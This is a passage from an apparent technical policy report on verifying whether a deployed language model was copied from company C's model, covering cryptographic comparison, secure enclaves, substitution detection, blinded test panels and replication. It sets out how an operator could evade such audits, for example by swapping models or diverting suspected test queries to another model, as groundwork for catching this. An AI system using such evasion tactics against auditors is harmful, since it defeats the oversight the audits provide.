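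Das and colleagues make projections for a model with 405 billion parameters; C's model is five times larger. If queries run one at a time, they project about 384 seconds per token with the fastest method and about 23 hours with the slowest. Collecting 3,000 first tokens this way would take 13 days even with the fastest method. Each query would also need about 4.9 terabytes of key material prepared in advance, or nearly 15,000 terabytes for all 3,000.

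With a zero-knowledge proof, C computes an answer or a fingerprint on its own machines and attaches a proof that the result came from the weights C committed to earlier. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one pass of C's model would take about 34 hours to prove, assuming the hardware had enough memory.

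These methods are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs about committed weights that can include a second checkpoint for comparison. Such a method might one day directly prove a relationship between two models.

The most practical use of cryptography today is for comparing fingerprints once each side has computed its own. Xu and Sheng outline three ways to do this with refusal vectors:

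- The owner publishes a fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from the right weights.
- The owner publishes a hash that roughly preserves similarity, which is cheap but which an attacker might forge.
- Both owners give their fingerprints to a trusted third party, which compares them in private.

Xu and Sheng treat all three as theoretical for now. But comparing two 512-bit hashes under encryption takes far less computation than running a model. The companies could compute their fingerprints in front of witnesses and use cryptography only for the final comparison, so neither has to show the other its fingerprint.

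| Arrangement | What each company gives up | Largest model with published measurements | Use with a two-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | C: reference answers; operator: nothing new | Any model behind a public service | Now, but easy to evade |
| Two rooms | Answers or fingerprints | No published lineage trial | Now, if both sides trust the site |
| Secure hardware | Only a score, if the chips hold | 397 billion parameters | Weight comparison looks feasible; running the model needs linked servers |
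| Jointly verified data centre | Commitments and a score | None built | Not yet |
| Computing on encrypted data | Only a score | 13 billion parameters | Not practical |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A fingerprint or answers, with a proof | 13 billion; 31 billion in a vendor's figures | Not yet for whole models |

For a dispute today, the coordinator should begin with the ordinary interface and move to two rooms if the result is contested. Secure hardware is worth adding inside those rooms because a thief would then have to get past both the guards and the chip.

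### Confirming that the suspect is the model in service

The operator could bring an innocent model to the site and keep serving another one. To catch this, the coordinator compares the delivered model with the answers it saved on the first day. Because the site has the weights, it can calculate how likely the delivered model was to produce each of those answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a suitable method. It scores how surprising each answer is for the model that supposedly wrote it, and counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above a typical one. Changing ordinary settings shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd at every temperature. The threshold comes from the genuine model's answers under many legitimate settings. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses from real services and included six substitute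 models.

A simpler method compares two batches of answers without calculating probabilities. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this method needed an average of only ten samples per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes to the model. It would miss some substitutions that the first method might catch, so the coordinator should run both.

The operator could also switch models after the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* suggests requiring the same weights in testing and deployment. Schnabl and colleagues built a small version of this, in which an enclave tests a model and records hashes of the model, the test code and the result in a public log. When the service later runs in an enclave, each answer carries an attestation that the tested model produced it.

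Their prototype ran a compressed eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.8 tokens a second. The same model, uncompressed, ran at 202 tokens a second on an unprotected graphics processor. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, and newer protected graphics processors should remove much of it. Without such a system, the coordinator can only say which model was in service on the days it collected answers.

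### The coded panel

The coordinator can replace the models' names with numbers, as the IAEA does with its samples, so that the tester can't favour either side. It hides the suspect model among 19 others. The tester receives C's reference and has to say which of the 20 models, if any, matches it.

A tester who guesses at random picks the suspect 5% of the time. Two testers who guess independently both pick it

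(1/20) × (1/20) = 0.0025

or 0.25% of the time. If both name the suspect, luck or favouritism is an unlikely explanation, provided the codes really hide its identity.

The 0.25% is not the chance that an innocent model would be accused. Two honest and competent testers will both pick an unrelated suspect nearly every time if it happens to resemble C's model more than the other 19 do. Coming first among 20 gives a *p* of 1/20, or 0.05, under the ranking formula used earlier, however many testers agree. The suspect must therefore also pass the threshold in the plan, and a case with serious penalties needs many more comparison models than fit on the panel.

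The other 19 models must therefore include close but unrelated ones. If they are all old or small, a strong recent model will stand out whatever its ancestry. If only three of the 20 look like leading models, a biased tester also has a one-in-three chance of guessing the suspect. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences within a model family can be subtle and easy for operators to blur, so the panel should also include close relatives of the open model the operator probably started from.

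A panel for this case might look like this.

| Members | Number | Innocent explanation they test |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 1 | – |
| Leading closed models from C's rivals | 5 | Strong recent models resemble one another |
| Leading models from B's country | 5 | Shared language and training text |
| Open models that the operator might have started from, retrained by the coordinator | 5 | The suspect descends from an open model |
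| Models trained on public web text containing many of C's answers | 4 | The suspect picked up C's style from the web |

The coordinator needs only answers from the closed models, so C's rivals don't have to supply weights. If A's law covers copied weights but not distillation, the panel should also include a student model distilled, with C's consent, from answers given by C's model. If the test flags the student too, it can't establish whether anyone copied the weights.

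#### Hiding the suspect from the tester

A model's style, language and refusals can reveal its identity even after its name is removed from its answers. A curious tester could even put the same prompts to the service in B and look for the matching file. The name is poor evidence anyway, since Tian found that DeepSeek's model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

For the agreement test, the coordinator can remove all of this. It gives the tester a table with one row per prompt, one column per model and a column for C's reference, but leaves out the prompts themselves. Within each row, it replaces each distinct first token with a different random number and uses the same number wherever that token repeats, so the tester can count agreements without seeing the tokens. Before sending the table, the coordinator files a cryptographic commitment to the list that links codes to models.

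The coordinator now has most of the opportunities to cheat, so observers from both states should watch it collect and code the answers.

Each tester should receive three panels in random order. One contains the suspect, another replaces the suspect with a derivative that C's engineers made from C's model under supervision, and the third contains only unrelated models. The coordinator uses fresh prompts and new codes for each panel and doesn't tell the testers which panel is which. If a tester misses the known derivative, the test isn't sensitive enough, and any match in the panel of unrelated models is a false alarm.

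### Repeating, reporting and keeping the record

The second laboratory should collect its own answers from the two rooms and, if possible, use a different method. If it only recalculates the first laboratory's table, it will catch arithmetic mistakes but repeat any error made in collecting the answers. Neither laboratory should learn the other's result before submitting its own.

Once both have reported, the coordinator reveals the codes and publishes the plan, every model's score, the threshold and the number of runs. The coordinator should also state what access the testers had and, if the operator refused to bring its weights, disclose the refusal and give the result from the public interface. If C refused to produce its reference, there should be no finding against the operator.

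*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the agreement test can show that two models are related but not which came from which. Both might descend from a third model. A careful tester would therefore report that the model in service on certain dates is related to C's, and separately list the evidence about which model came from the other, such as C's dated deposit and the operator's training checkpoints.

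The laboratories can return or destroy the models soon after the test, but each company must keep its own encrypted copy until the last appeal ends. The coordinator keeps the hashes of both files, the saved answers, the prompts, the code list, the programs and the attestations. It should publish only part of the question set. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs which show that a model responds to a secret planted question, while keeping the question secret. These could eventually let C convince a court and still use the same questions in the next case.

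### How a failed test shows itself

If the delivered model assigns low probability to many of the saved answers, this suggests that the operator substituted it for the model in service. If the operator was diverting only the questions it suspected were tests to another model, the service will resemble C's model on everyday questions but not on obvious test questions. The coordinator should then discard the result from the delivered copy and ask to inspect the machines in service.

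C may have supplied the **wrong checkpoint**, such as last year's version, by mistake or to hide a leak. The file won't match the hash that C lodged for the current version, or the testers will fail to recognise the derivative that C's engineers made from it. Another sign is that the suspect scores just below the threshold against the supplied version but higher against a fingerprint of a different one. The testers can rerun the comparison with the right version, but they have to count the extra attempt when they set the threshold.

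If the stored prompts leak, an operator can train the suspect to avoid C's answers, but will probably push its agreement with C below that of unrelated models. Suppose unrelated models agree with C's reference on 48 to 54% of 1,000 stored prompts, and the suspect agrees on only 40%. By the agreement test's formula, that is 3.6 standard errors below the lowest unrelated model. If the suspect then agrees on 62% of freshly drawn prompts, somebody has almost certainly leaked the stored set. The coordinator should retire that set, check who had access to it and rely on the fresh prompts.

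Two laboratories can disagree even if neither cheated. If a test catches 90% of real derivatives and the errors are independent, they will disagree about a real derivative 18% of the time. They should first exchange their raw tables and recalculate each other's scores. If the recalculated scores differ from the originals, one of the laboratories has a software error. If they match, the disagreement probably comes from how the laboratories collected the answers, and they can check the chat format, temperature and precision.

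If they find no mistake, a third laboratory should run the test from the beginning. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict catches about 97% of real derivatives. If each laboratory has a 1% false-match rate, it wrongly flags about 0.03% of unrelated models. Shared errors would raise that figure, so the third laboratory should choose its own comparison models. If its score is also inconclusive, the coordinator should report that the test couldn't settle the question.
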